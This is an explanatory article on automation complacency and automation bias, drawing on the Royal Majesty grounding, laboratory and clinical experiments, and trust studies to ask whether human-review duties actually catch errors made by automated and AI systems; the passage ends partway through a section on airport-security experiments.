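# Automation complacency and whether human-review requirements improve error detection

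## What do complacency, trust and human review mean?

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its risk of failure warrants, so that the person in charge misses failures or notices them late. The idea comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and developed around cockpits and industrial control rooms. It now matters well beyond those settings because many laws and contracts impose a review duty, which requires a person to review decisions made by an artificial intelligence (AI) system. These rules assume that the person will catch mistakes, but people who supervise a system that rarely fails tend to look at it less, which puts that assumption in doubt.

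### The Royal Majesty

The literature on automation often cites the grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty. On 10 June 1995, the ship was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard when it ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. Its officers believed they were about 17 miles from that spot. Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), traces the start of the trouble to a loose cable.

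About 52 minutes after departure, the connection between the ship's GPS receiver and its antenna separated enough to cut off the satellite signal. The receiver automatically switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from the last known position, speed and heading. The estimate did not correct for wind or current, and an east-north-easterly wind slowly pushed the ship off its track. By the NTSB's count, more than 34 hours passed without anyone on the bridge noticing.

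The receiver signalled the change with a one-second series of chirps, then showed "SOL" and "DR" in small characters on a screen three inches high. But it was in the chart room, away from the console where the officers kept watch, and the installer had not connected its output for an external alarm. The autopilot, made by another manufacturer, was not programmed to recognise the marker that labelled the GPS data invalid. It had its own alarm, which sounded when the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's dead-reckoning estimate. Once the GPS receiver was also dead reckoning, from the same compass and speed readings, the two positions were practically identical and the alarm stayed silent. Earlier losses of signal had usually set it off, so the officers had some reason to take its silence as a sign that the receiver still had a signal.

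Several other sources would have exposed the error. Loran-C, a radio navigation system with transmitters on land, showed the true position at the site of the grounding. The second officer treated it as a backup in case the GPS failed. Two of his colleagues testified that they had compared the two systems from time to time, but the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking them. The depth alarm was set to 0 metres, its harbour setting. At the usual 3 metres, it might have sounded as much as 40 minutes before the grounding. The chief officer saw a buoy on radar when and where he expected the one that marks the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, and he did not confirm it by eye. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck well to the west. The officer who relieved him never saw the next buoy in the lanes but told the master that he had, because the GPS showed the ship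 on track. When lookouts reported red lights, and later blue and white water ahead, he acknowledged the reports but took no action.

The master required his officers to plot the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, apparently as a check on the system. They did so, but they took the coordinates from the GPS, so the marks on the chart agreed with the electronic map. The NTSB judged that the exercise did nothing to verify the GPS data.

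The NTSB found that the probable cause included the watch officers' "overreliance" on the automated features of the bridge, the cruise line's failure to train them, deficiencies in the design of the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the cues he had. It thought the ship would probably not have grounded if the automation had better suited the people using it. The explanation therefore includes complacency, but also an alarm that sounded for only one second in another room.

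### Complacency and automation bias

Definitions of complacency vary, but in a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey identified three shared features: a person is responsible for monitoring an automated system, the person monitors it less than some standard requires, and performance suffers as a result.

Calling someone's behaviour complacent requires a standard of checking that existed before the accident. Someone who seldom looks at a reliable machine may be behaving sensibly, since watching it takes attention away from other things, and a missed failure does not by itself prove that the person looked too little. On the Royal Majesty, the standard was the traditional seafaring practice of using at least two independent sources of position. The NTSB suggested that the officers may have thought this unnecessary after three and a half years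 of good service from the GPS. A clerk who approves several hundred computer recommendations a week may have no comparable rule, and without one it is hard to say how much checking would have been enough.

Automation bias, a related concept, means using an automated recommendation in place of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. It can lead to omission errors, in which a person fails to act on a problem because the automation did not flag it, and commission errors, in which a person follows a recommendation that is wrong. Complacency concerns how much a person checks, whereas automation bias concerns how the person uses the automation's recommendation. The two overlap because a person who relies on the recommendation instead of searching for evidence will also check less, and either can cause an omission error.

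Both occurred on the Royal Majesty. For hours, the officers read coordinates from the GPS screen without taking in the warning letters displayed on it, which was a failure of monitoring. The second officer's later error was different, because he received the lookouts' reports but gave more weight to the map display.

### Trust and reliance

The crew's trust in the GPS is different from their reliance on it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that draws on research into trust between people as well as trust in machines, calls for more care with the word "trust". It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, which includes using the automation, accepting its output and leaving it unchecked. Monitoring means looking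 at the automation's output or at the information needed to test it. Researchers usually measure trust by asking people for ratings, while they can measure monitoring through evidence such as eye movements, clicks and time spent.

Lee and See treat trust as an attitude. Beliefs about the automation shape that attitude, which shapes an intention to rely on the automation, and the intention becomes an action if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent this. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it but have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect whether the operator uses it. Trust therefore influences reliance but does not determine it. The same is true of checking. A reviewer who distrusts an AI tool may still approve its output when the queue is long, and one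 who trusts it may check every case because a supervisor is counting the checks, so a trust rating cannot replace a record of what the reviewer did.

Trust should be calibrated, meaning that it matches what the automation can do, so high trust is not a fault in itself. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds the system's capabilities and "distrust" for trust that falls short of them. They link overtrust to misuse, which is inappropriate reliance, and distrust to disuse, which is the rejection of automation that would have helped. The receiver on the Royal Majesty deserved a good deal of trust on most days. The crew trusted it just as much after it changed mode because they did not know that it had.

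### Why monitoring is a poor job for a person

In *Ironies of Automation*, published twelve years before the grounding, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that the usual way of automating a plant makes such failures likely. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, much of which is watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

Her first objection draws on laboratory studies of vigilance, which had found that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens on the display. Detecting rare faults therefore requires an automatic alarm, but the operator will not notice when the alarm fails if the system has behaved acceptably for a long time. Managers sometimes try to enforce attention by making the operator keep a log, but people can write down numbers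 without noticing what they are. The hourly plots on the Royal Majesty come close to what she described.

Bainbridge thought another objection, about competence, was the more serious one. The operator must judge whether the automatic system is doing the job well, even though the company installed it because it does the job better than the operator. If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, no one can follow its decisions as it makes them, so the operator can only check whether the results look acceptable. And if people turned to the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear whose answer should prevail when the two disagree. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task". Operators who only watch also lose the practice they would need in order to take over.

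*Ironies of Automation* is an argument built on earlier findings, and some parts of it apply more widely than others. The half-hour limit comes from displays on which almost nothing happens, and a caseworker who gets a new file every few minutes is in a different situation. The point about competence applies to any reviewer of a system that outperforms people at the task. But even a reviewer who cannot repeat the system's reasoning may find it easy to compare its result with independent evidence. The officers could not have recomputed a satellite fix by hand, for example, but any of them could have checked it against the Loran-C.

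The makers of the Royal Majesty's autopilot also warned in their instructions, which the NTSB reproduced, that a navigator may lose interest in overseeing a system that works faultlessly. They intended to solve this in the next stage of development by automating the supervision too.

### Three arrangements that go by the name of human review

In its core sense, "human review" means that a person examines an AI decision and has the power to change it, either before it takes effect or on appeal. The term is also used more loosely in this field for people who watch a machine at work, which is quite a different job.

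A ship's officer, a pilot with the autopilot engaged and a control-room operator all monitor a continuous process. The system acts on its own unless the person steps in, so doing nothing has the same effect as approving what it does. Failures are rare and happen without warning.

Some reviewers must approve each recommendation, such as a radiologist who signs off an AI-drafted report or an official who confirms a computer's proposal to refuse a benefit. Every case comes to them, usually with the machine's answer attached, and nothing should happen until they act. Approval becoming a formality is a greater danger here than attention drifting from a screen.

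In an appeal, a reviewer examines a decision after someone affected by it objects. The reviewer sees only contested cases, often with new evidence from the person who objected. Appeals therefore miss errors that nobody contests, including mistakes in a person's favour and mistakes the person does not know about.

Most laboratory evidence on complacency concerns the first of these jobs, with volunteers watching simulated cockpits or process plants. Experiments on automation bias are closer to approving single recommendations, since they give people advice that is sometimes wrong. Researchers have studied appeals much less in the laboratory. Review duties often concern decisions about individual people, where the reviewer approves a recommendation or hears an appeal, so using a finding from a simulated cockpit as evidence for or against these duties requires a reason to think it applies to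 them.

Human oversight is a broader term than human review. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it as people deliberately monitoring an AI system, and intervening where necessary, to reduce the risks of using it for a particular task. They distinguish three kinds. Real-time oversight includes a radiologist correcting one patient's report. In systemic oversight, a developer watches for a decline in performance over many cases and retrains the system. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. Reviewing single decisions is mainly real-time oversight, so a hospital that does this poorly could still detect a failing system from its aggregate figures.

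### Counting errors

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and they point out that overseers can also introduce errors. A full account of a reviewer's work therefore needs to include the errors the reviewer introduces as well as those the reviewer catches.

Suppose a spam filter sorts 1,000 messages in a month and puts 50 in the wrong folder. Its AI error rate (*e*), the share of decisions that are wrong before review, is 5 per cent. The owner of the mailbox then checks the folders and moves 30 of those 50 messages to the right one. The detection rate (*h*), the share of the AI's wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects, is 60 per cent. The owner also moves 19 of the 950 correctly sorted messages to the wrong folder. The false correction rate (*f*), the share of right decisions that the reviewer changes to wrong ones, is 2 per cent. Whether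 review leaves fewer messages in the wrong folder depends on all three rates.

Organisations often have only a fourth figure, the override rate, which is the share of AI decisions that reviewers change, for better or worse. In the mailbox, 20 of the filter's 50 errors remain after the owner's review. But the override rate is 4.9 per cent, nearly the same as the filter's error rate, so someone who saw only those two numbers might think the owner had found almost every mistake. The counts also give all errors equal weight, although a job offer lost in the spam folder does more harm than a newsletter in the inbox.

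A review duty is supposed to reduce errors in four steps: the organisation appoints a reviewer, the reviewer checks the AI's decisions, the checks find errors, and reviewers correct more mistakes than they introduce. Any step can fail even when the earlier ones succeed. On the Royal Majesty, the master's order was in force, officers were always on watch, and they plotted the ship's position, but they took the positions from the instrument they were supposed to be checking. Each step also needs different evidence. A staff roster can prove that a reviewer was present, and a record of clicks or reading time can suggest that the reviewer checked. Measuring the detection rate and the false correction rate requires a set of cases where someone knows the right answer, which is harder to get.

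## When do people stop noticing that automation has failed?

Experimenters plant failures in the automation, so they know what a participant should have caught and can calculate a detection rate. In more than thirty years of such experiments, that rate has depended heavily on what else the participant had to do.

### Watching a radar screen with and without help

One of the first experiments to look for complacency did not find it. In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) had 40 students monitor a simulated radar display for two hours. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, and the students had to spot any two on the same path at the same altitude. They could only find such a pair by comparing the altitude figures beside the aircraft, which took constant effort. Half of the students had a computer aid that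 announced the pairs it found. The experimenters warned these students that the aid would miss a few pairs and that catching those was an important part of their job. The aid missed two of the 24 pairs.

The students with the aid caught 35 of the 40 conflicts it missed (two for each of 20 students), and the students without it caught 36 of the same 40. The aid slowed people down at first. Its users took 28 seconds on average to find the first conflict it missed, against 14 seconds for the other group, but by the end of the session the gap was about two seconds. Both groups reported similar effort and attentiveness, and the students in both groups missed conflicts only in the last half hour.

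Thackray and Touchstone thought the students might have tried hard because they saw themselves as the system's backup, and they warned against applying the result to equipment that rarely fails. There were also only nine misses in total, so the experiment could rule out a collapse in detection but not a moderate decline.

### Three tasks at once

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) made complacency a standard topic with an experiment that gave people more to do than the radar study had. According to a NASA memorandum, *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002), the researchers suspected that the radar study had been too short, and too easy because its participants only had to monitor. Having more to do turned out to matter a great deal. Their suspicion about the study's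 length looks weak, since their own participants also worked for two hours in total and the effect appeared after about 20 minutes.

Each participant did three jobs at once in a flight simulation on a personal computer. They kept a drifting marker on target by hand, managed the fuel in a set of tanks, and supervised an automatic monitor that detected and corrected engine malfunctions. When the monitor missed a malfunction, the participant was supposed to notice and correct it.

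The monitor caught 87.5 per cent of malfunctions throughout for some people and 56.25 per cent throughout for others. For the rest, it switched between the two rates every ten minutes. People with a constant monitor detected 33 per cent of the malfunctions it missed, while people with an alternating monitor detected 82 per cent.

Prinzel reports that people in this experiment did about equally badly with the good constant monitor and the poor one, even though the poor one missed seven malfunctions in sixteen. Detection suffered because the monitor's performance never changed, so the usual summary of the experiment, that reliable automation makes people complacent, does not quite fit. Prinzel's explanation draws on the psychologist Ellen Langer, who argued that people who accept a first impression without thinking tend to keep it as long as their experience repeats itself. A monitor that keeps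 getting better and worse would disturb such an impression. The detection rates are consistent with this explanation, but the experiment did not test it against others.

In a second experiment, participants supervised only the engine monitor. They detected nearly all of its failures, and its reliability made no difference. So people could see the malfunctions when they had nothing else to do. This also counts against Bainbridge's half-hour limit on vigilance as an explanation for the first result, because watching the screen was at least as monotonous in the second experiment. The finding fits the radar study too, where the students had little to distract them from looking for conflicts.

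In 1997, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman tested whether participants had missed the failures because the engine gauges sat away from the middle of the screen, where they were busy with the marker. They moved the gauges to the centre. According to Prinzel, people still monitored poorly when the automation's reliability was constant and well when it varied.

### Rarer failures and more experienced people

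Even the better automated monitor in these experiments missed one malfunction in eight, which would be intolerable in a real aircraft. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, came closer to ordinary conditions by including only one failure in a whole session. People were more likely to miss it when they had other tasks or when it occurred late in the session. One failure per person gives only a coarse measurement, but the result suggests that the 1993 findings were not due to unusually unreliable automation.

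Most of these participants were students, but Parasuraman and Manzey conclude in their review that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. A plausible reason is that someone who spends a thousand hours with a reliable system gets a lot of practice at using it and almost none at catching its failures.

In a more realistic test, a simulation of future air traffic management, experienced and fully qualified controllers used an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. While the aid was reliable, it improved their performance and lowered their workload. When it was inaccurate, they detected one particular conflict better without it. The students in the 1989 study showed no such loss, but the two studies differed in so many ways that expertise may not be the reason.

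Pilots can also be slow to abandon automation that has visibly failed. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes experiments by Victor Riley in which people could choose whether to hand a simple sorting task to an automatic system. Among students, 35 per cent used it under normal conditions and 50 per cent when they were busy, and the share did not drop after the system failed. In a follow-up with pilots, a third kept using the system the whole time it was failing. These figures measure reliance, not monitoring, so some of those pilots may have known about the failures and decided the help was still worth having. The students' figures also show that people often decline automation when they have the choice.

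People also differ a good deal in how well they notice failures. Gawron reports a 2001 study in which 40 students filled in a questionnaire on their attitudes to automation, designed to measure their potential for complacency. They then did the same three kinds of task as in 1993, and those who had scored above the median were worse at noticing the automation's failures.

### When the automation gives advice

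The engine monitor could only cause omission errors, by failing to act. An aid that also recommends actions can cause commission errors too.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, looked for both kinds of error in 25 pilots who flew aircraft with computerised cockpits. In simulated flights, the automation sometimes failed without warning, for example by not carrying out a pilot's instruction, and the pilots missed roughly half of these failures. They also received a false engine-fire message that the other instruments did not support, and nearly all of them shut the engine down. Afterwards, pilots tended to "remember" supporting signs that had never appeared. When an organisation asks reviewers to explain how they reached a decision, a sincere account may therefore describe checks that did not happen. The experiment varied how accountable the pilots were for their performance,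 but all of them had the automation, so we can't tell how many of these errors they would have made without it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) included that comparison in a later experiment with students, reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?*. The students did a simplified flight task in which they tracked a target and watched a set of gauges. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), there were 80 volunteers, and half had a computer that monitored the gauges and recommended what to do. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. When it failed to report an event, the students using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for the same events among those with only the gauges. Some students also followed recommendations that contradicted both their training and the gauges, although they knew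 the gauges were always right.

Aviation Today treated this as a warning about cockpit design. The comparison shows that an aid can make people miss things they would easily have seen without it. But it covers only the events where the aid failed, and an aid that handles most events well could still reduce errors overall.

For years, many radiologists read mammograms with software that marks suspicious areas of the image. In *Effects of Incorrect Computer-Aided Detection Output on Human Decision-Making in Mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) showed 60 sets of mammograms, 30 of which contained cancer, to 20 professional readers who had the software's marks and another 19 readers who did not. The readers without the software detected 46 per cent of the cancers it had failed to mark, compared with 21 per cent for the readers with it.

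This is strong evidence that professionals make omission errors, but the groups contained different readers, so differences in skill could explain some of the gap. The researchers also chose the films so that the software's output was wrong for half of the cancers, a much higher error rate than readers would have seen in their clinics.

Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that the word "over-reliance" can misdescribe the readers' errors. It suggests a single cause and a single remedy, usually training or a new procedure, when several mechanisms may be at work. Suppose a reader notices a faint shadow, sees that the software has not marked it, and decides that it is probably harmless. This reader has examined the whole film but mistakenly treated the missing mark as evidence, so an order to look more carefully would not correct the error.

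### Doctors and current AI

The software in the 2004 study was primitive by today's standards, and the pilots' automation did not use machine learning. More recent experiments with doctors suggest that the problem persists with newer technology.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right grade about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, that fell to about 20 per cent for the least experienced and about 46 per cent for the most experienced. In aviation, by contrast, one finding was that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors. Experience may protect people better when they form their own opinion of every case than when they wait for a rare failure, though these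 studies did not test this.

Language models also give reasons for their answers, and fluent reasons can make a wrong answer look sound. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken 20 hours of AI training. Each doctor worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. One group received correct advice on all six, while the other group's advice contained deliberate errors in three. The first group scored about 85 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and the second about 73 per cent.

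The training evidently did not make the doctors immune to wrong advice. But the comparison group received correct advice rather than none, so the 12-point difference combines the harm done by the errors with the loss of the help that correct advice provides. A third group working without advice would have separated the two effects. The errors were also planted, and doctors may find it easier or harder to spot errors that a model makes by itself.

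In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Viñas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave doctors feedback on whether the AI was right, which reviewers often lack. In two experiments, an AI system sorted fictitious patients into those who were highly sensitive to a treatment and those who were not. The sorting was meaningless because the treatment had the same effect on both groups. The doctors treated one patient after another and saw the results, so they could have discovered this. In the first experiment, the treatment was moderately effective for everyone, and the doctors generally kept trusting the classification. In the second, it had no effect on anyone, and the doctors failed to realise that either.

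The first experiment suggests that showing reviewers the outcomes of past decisions will not necessarily teach them that an AI system is wrong, even if they are professionals. The second is harder to interpret. Even without an AI system, people often believe that a useless treatment works when some patients get better anyway, so the classification may not have caused that mistake. And because the patients and the treatment were invented, the doctors could not use their medical knowledge to challenge the AI, as they might in a clinic.

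### Is it wrong to look so seldom?

All of these experiments count missed failures. Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and Complacency*, objected that such counts cannot establish complacency, because complacency depends on how much checking was warranted. Even an operator who divided attention perfectly would seldom check a source that rarely fails, and would miss failures that occurred between checks. A careless operator would also miss failures, so researchers cannot use detection rates to distinguish the two.

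A simple model makes the objection more concrete. Suppose that each check costs *c*, that failures begin at an average rate of *λ* per hour, and that each failure costs *L* for every hour it goes unnoticed. Someone who checks every *T* hours spends *c*/*T* per hour on checking. A failure lasts *T*/2 hours on average before the next check reveals it, so failures cost *λLT*/2 per hour. The total is lowest when

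*T* = √(2*c* / *λL*)

If a check costs $10, an unnoticed failure costs $20 an hour, and a failure begins once every 100 hours, the best interval between checks is 10 hours. If failures become rarer, beginning once every 10,000 hours, the best interval is 100 hours. The average failure then goes unnoticed for 50 hours instead of 5, but the combined cost of checks and failures falls from $2 an hour to $0.20. An accident investigator who saw only the 50-hour delay would probably blame the operator, even though the operator was checking at the best interval.

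This explanation does not easily fit the 1993 results. By the same formula, participants should have checked the monitor that missed seven of sixteen malfunctions nearly twice as often as the one that missed two. If they had adjusted their checking to the risk, they should have caught a larger share of the poor monitor's failures, but they did not. People with the alternating monitor also caught far more failures while doing the same three jobs. Still, nobody had told the participants how serious a missed malfunction was compared with a wandering marker or an empty tank, and without that information we cannot define an optimal rate of checking to compare with theirs.

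In the questionnaire study that Gawron describes, students with high complacency scores were worse at tracking as well as at monitoring. This suggests that they weren't neglecting the automation because they were sensibly putting their effort into tracking, since that should have made their tracking better. But students with higher scores also tended to be more prone to boredom and everyday lapses of attention, so the questionnaire may have identified people who are easily distracted rather than people who are complacent about machines.

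Later researchers responded to Moray and Inagaki by measuring how thoroughly operators checked the automation. Bahner and Manzey, for instance, compared the readings that operators opened with the full set needed to verify an automated diagnosis, and found that many opened too few. This partly answers the objection, because it supplies a standard for checking and shows that people accepted diagnoses they had not fully verified. But a complete check is not always worth the time, so an operator who falls short of it may still be checking sensibly.

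The objection also affects how to read the medical studies. Doctors form their habits with tools that are usually right, and the experimenter then gives them one that is wrong on half of the difficult cases. Their detection rate shows how often doctors with those habits miss such errors. Whether the habits are bad depends on how often the tool fails in practice, which few doctors can know.

When people stop noticing failures also depends on who is harmed by them. In the model, the same person does the checking and bears the harm of an unnoticed failure. But when a caseworker reviews benefit decisions, each check takes the caseworker's time, while the applicant bears most of the harm from a wrong refusal. The caseworker may therefore check as often as is worthwhile for them, which is much less often than the applicant would want. A review duty can require more checking than the reviewer would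 choose, but someone has to set that standard. If a rule only requires a person to be present, the caseworker still decides how much to check.

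## Do operators who distrust automation check it more, and do they find more errors?

Some experiments find that people watch automation more closely when they trust it less, so a caseworker who distrusts an automated system might check more of its decisions even without a rule requiring it. But much of the evidence comes from one kind of simulated dairy, and few of the studies counted the errors people found.

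There is good reason to expect operators who distrust automation to check it more. Lee and See describe trust as a substitute for supervision when watching a person or machine directly becomes impractical, so operators who lose that trust should start checking again.

### The simulated dairy

The claim rests largely on two experiments with a simulated milk pasteurisation plant, reported in Muir and Moray's *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996). Jieun Lee rebuilt the simulation and described it in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020). Raw milk flows from a vat through a pump and a heater. In Lee's version, milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius goes to the output vat, hotter milk burns and goes to waste, and cooler milk returns to the start. The operator tries to pasteurise as much milk as possible without emptying the main vat. The operator has to control the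 heater manually, but can either type in a pump rate or leave the pump to an automatic controller.

The experimenters could make the pump malfunction. In Jieun Lee's version, which followed the original design, the pump sometimes delivered 10 per cent more milk than the operator had requested, and sometimes its output fluctuated at random. The display could be wrong in the same two ways. After each run, operators marked a line to show, among other things, how much they trusted the pump and how predictable they found it.

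In Muir and Moray's original experiments, trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered it, even one that had no effect on the plant's performance. Operators used the automation when they trusted it and preferred to do the work by hand when they didn't. They also monitored the automation more when they trusted it less.

This relationship doesn't show that distrust made operators watch the pump more closely. A faulty pump gives operators a reason to rate it lower and also a reason to watch it, because someone has to correct for the fault. Trust ratings would then fall as monitoring rose, even if trust had no effect on monitoring.

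According to Jieun Lee, operators in the original experiment ran the pump automatically only about 12 per cent of the time. Their distrust may have made them watch the automation more closely, but they controlled the pump manually for most of the session. The office equivalent is a caseworker who ignores the computer's recommendations and decides every case from scratch. That might avoid some of the computer's errors, but it introduces the caseworker's own and gives up the help the organisation bought the system to provide.

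### What it costs to keep distrusted automation running

An operator who distrusts the pump but leaves it on automatic must still watch the process, because the milk may be too hot or the vat may be emptying, and must also check whether the pump is delivering the right flow. If the gauge may also be wrong, the operator has to compare its reading with the changing level in the vat, and nobody is adjusting the heater during that time. A caseworker in the same position has to read the file and also check whether the computer has read it correctly.

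The model of checking in the previous section can show why growing distrust might first increase checking and then end it. In that example, the automation failed every 100 hours, the best interval between checks was 10 hours, and the total cost was $2 an hour. Suppose doing the whole job by hand costs $3 an hour, and operators differ in how often they expect the automation to fail.

An operator who wrongly expects a failure every 50 hours will check about every 7 hours and expect a total cost of $2.83 an hour. That is still cheaper than working by hand, so the operator keeps the automation on. The extra checking raises the true cost to only about $2.12 an hour and shortens the average failure from 5 hours to 3.5. But an operator who expects a failure every 25 hours would want to check every 5 hours and would expect a total cost of $4 an hour. This operator would probably switch the automation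 off, although working by hand costs $1 an hour more than using the automation and checking it at the best interval.

Whether people switch also depends on how confident they are in their own ability. A 1994 experiment by John Lee and Moray used the same kind of plant. Participants who left most of the work to the automation generally trusted it more than their own manual control, and those who mostly worked by hand generally had more confidence in themselves. A reviewer who distrusts an AI system but has even less confidence in their own judgement may therefore keep approving its decisions.

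### Other evidence that distrust increases monitoring

*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), John Lee's doctoral research, found that operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it. This result came from the last of four experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant. Certain patterns in the order in which operators looked at information went with poor performance, so monitoring well evidently depends on more than how often someone looks. Moray chaired Lee's doctoral committee, and the 1996 study used the same kind of simulated plant, so Lee's result gives the 1996 finding less independent support than a study from another laboratory would.

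Bailey and Scerbo (2007) provide some of that independent support in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*. In two studies, people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring automated systems, and those who trusted the automation more monitored it less effectively. How well people monitor is more relevant to a review requirement than how often they glance at the system. Trust was only one influence, however. Bailey concluded in his earlier dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (2004), that a more complex task and long experience with a very reliable system may severely impair a person's ability to notice unexpected states.

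Experiments that change people's trust without changing the machine give better evidence about cause. Jieun Lee describes a 2018 experiment by Körber and colleagues in which drivers received different introductions to the same kind of automated driving system. Drivers whose introduction encouraged trust relied on the system more and paid less attention. The difference in attitude seems to have changed their monitoring, but the experiment shows only that encouraging trust reduces attention. Discouraging trust could have a different effect, since people might stop using the system.

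Distrust can also wear off. In a 2019 driving study by Kraus and colleagues, which Jieun Lee also describes, drivers' trust fell immediately after the automation asked them to take over, then kept rising as the system worked without errors. In John Lee's first experiment, too, a fault affected trust over several trials. A reviewer who catches a serious AI error may be suspicious for a while, but the suspicion probably won't last if the next several hundred decisions look right.

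### What the failed replications tested

The 1996 study's entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, *Trust in automation. Part II*, lists one attempt to repeat the study and records the outcome as "failed". That attempt is the 2021 journal article on Jieun Lee's first experiment, and the failure concerns a different finding from the one about monitoring.

Muir and Moray found that faith, meaning the belief that a machine will cope with situations it has not yet met, was the best predictor of overall trust at first. Dependability, meaning that people can rely on the machine as a whole, was the best predictor next, and predictability, meaning that the machine behaves consistently, was the best predictor last. Muir had expected the opposite order, based on a theory of how trust grows between people.

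Jieun Lee's first experiment used 12 male students, three of whom let the plant crash and were excluded from the analysis. Among the other nine, dependability was the best predictor of trust at every stage. *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* (Long, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports two further experiments in which dependability came first, and predictability and faith came later. These results cast doubt on the order in which trust is thought to develop.

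The replications neither support nor contradict the claim that distrustful operators monitor automation more. Jieun Lee recorded trust ratings, the plant's output, manual adjustments to the pump and how long the pump ran on automatic, none of which shows what the operators looked at. The failure to replicate that Long and colleagues report concerns the order in which trust develops, not monitoring.

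Jieun Lee tested the link between trust and use and found a weaker one than the 1996 study, which had reported a high correlation. Her correlation was 0.31, so trust accounted for about 10 per cent of the variation in how long operators used the automatic pump. Even this figure needs to be read with caution, because it pools 324 runs from only nine people. Three of them never used the automatic pump and three always did, so any changes in those six people's trust between runs did not affect their choice.

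Her students also used the automatic pump for 64 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent in the original. This may be because they had grown up with more automation, but in interviews after the experiment, many said they found manual control difficult and thought the automatic pump would get them a better score.

### How closely behaviour follows trust

Later work suggests that the correlation is also weak outside Jieun Lee's plant. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed studies that measured both trust in automation and dependence on it (roughly, reliance). On average, the correlation across people was "quite low", so people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more.

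A drop in one person's trust may well lead that person to change behaviour, even though comparing two people's trust ratings is a poor way to tell which of them relies on the automation more. This difference may explain an apparent conflict with another of John Lee's results. His statistical model of trust and self-confidence accounted for between 61 and 87 per cent of the variation in operators' use of the automatic controllers, but it followed people over time, allowed for each person's general bias towards manual or automatic control, and could account for the operator's recent actions.

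The best evidence from a real workplace comes from British railway signallers. In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) observed 21 signallers, all with at least five years' experience of a system that sets train routes automatically. Signallers watch what the system does and can set a route themselves before it acts. An observer noted each signaller's activity every five seconds for 90 minutes. The signallers then rated their agreement with 19 statements about the system, including one that they trusted it.

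The signallers spent an average of 48 per cent of the time monitoring and doing nothing else, with a range of 16 to 73 per cent. Balfe and colleagues expected the less trusting signallers to monitor more, but they found no difference in trust between those who monitored most and those who monitored least on each workstation. Signallers who intervened less often did trust the system more, and were more likely to say that they understood how it worked and why it made its decisions.

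The monitoring result is a reason not to assume that the laboratory finding applies everywhere, but it is not strong evidence that trust makes no difference. The analysis included only 19 signallers and compared a group of eight with a group of six. The observers also judged monitoring partly from posture, and could not always tell whether someone leaning back with hands behind the head was paying attention. Signallers who spent more time on things other than signalling, such as chatting, were more likely to have confidence in the system when they were unsure about one of its decisions. Because this time tended to replace monitoring, the result hints that signallers who trust the system more monitor it less, as expected.

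Signallers who trusted the system less kept it running but overruled it more, which suggests that experienced operators act on their doubts by intervening rather than by turning automation off. Signallers rarely turn the system off completely, and a signaller chose not to use it in only one of the 24 observation periods. Balfe and colleagues did not assess whether the interventions were right, so some may have prevented delays and others may have replaced good routes with worse ones.

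### Do distrustful people find more errors?

Drzakowski's *The Effects of Person and Machine Characteristics on Operator Use and Monitoring* (2005) comes closer to answering this. In a simulation of airport security, 253 students looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of luggage, with help from an automatic weapons detector. For some students, the detector was right 85 per cent of the time and never broke down. For others, it was right 65 per cent of the time and failed to work on about a quarter of the bags.

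At first, the students could choose whether to use the detector, and they used it so little that there were hardly any disagreements to study. Drzakowski therefore made it compulsory for the second half of the sample. When the detector was optional, students who trusted it less also used it less and worked manually instead, as in the dairy.

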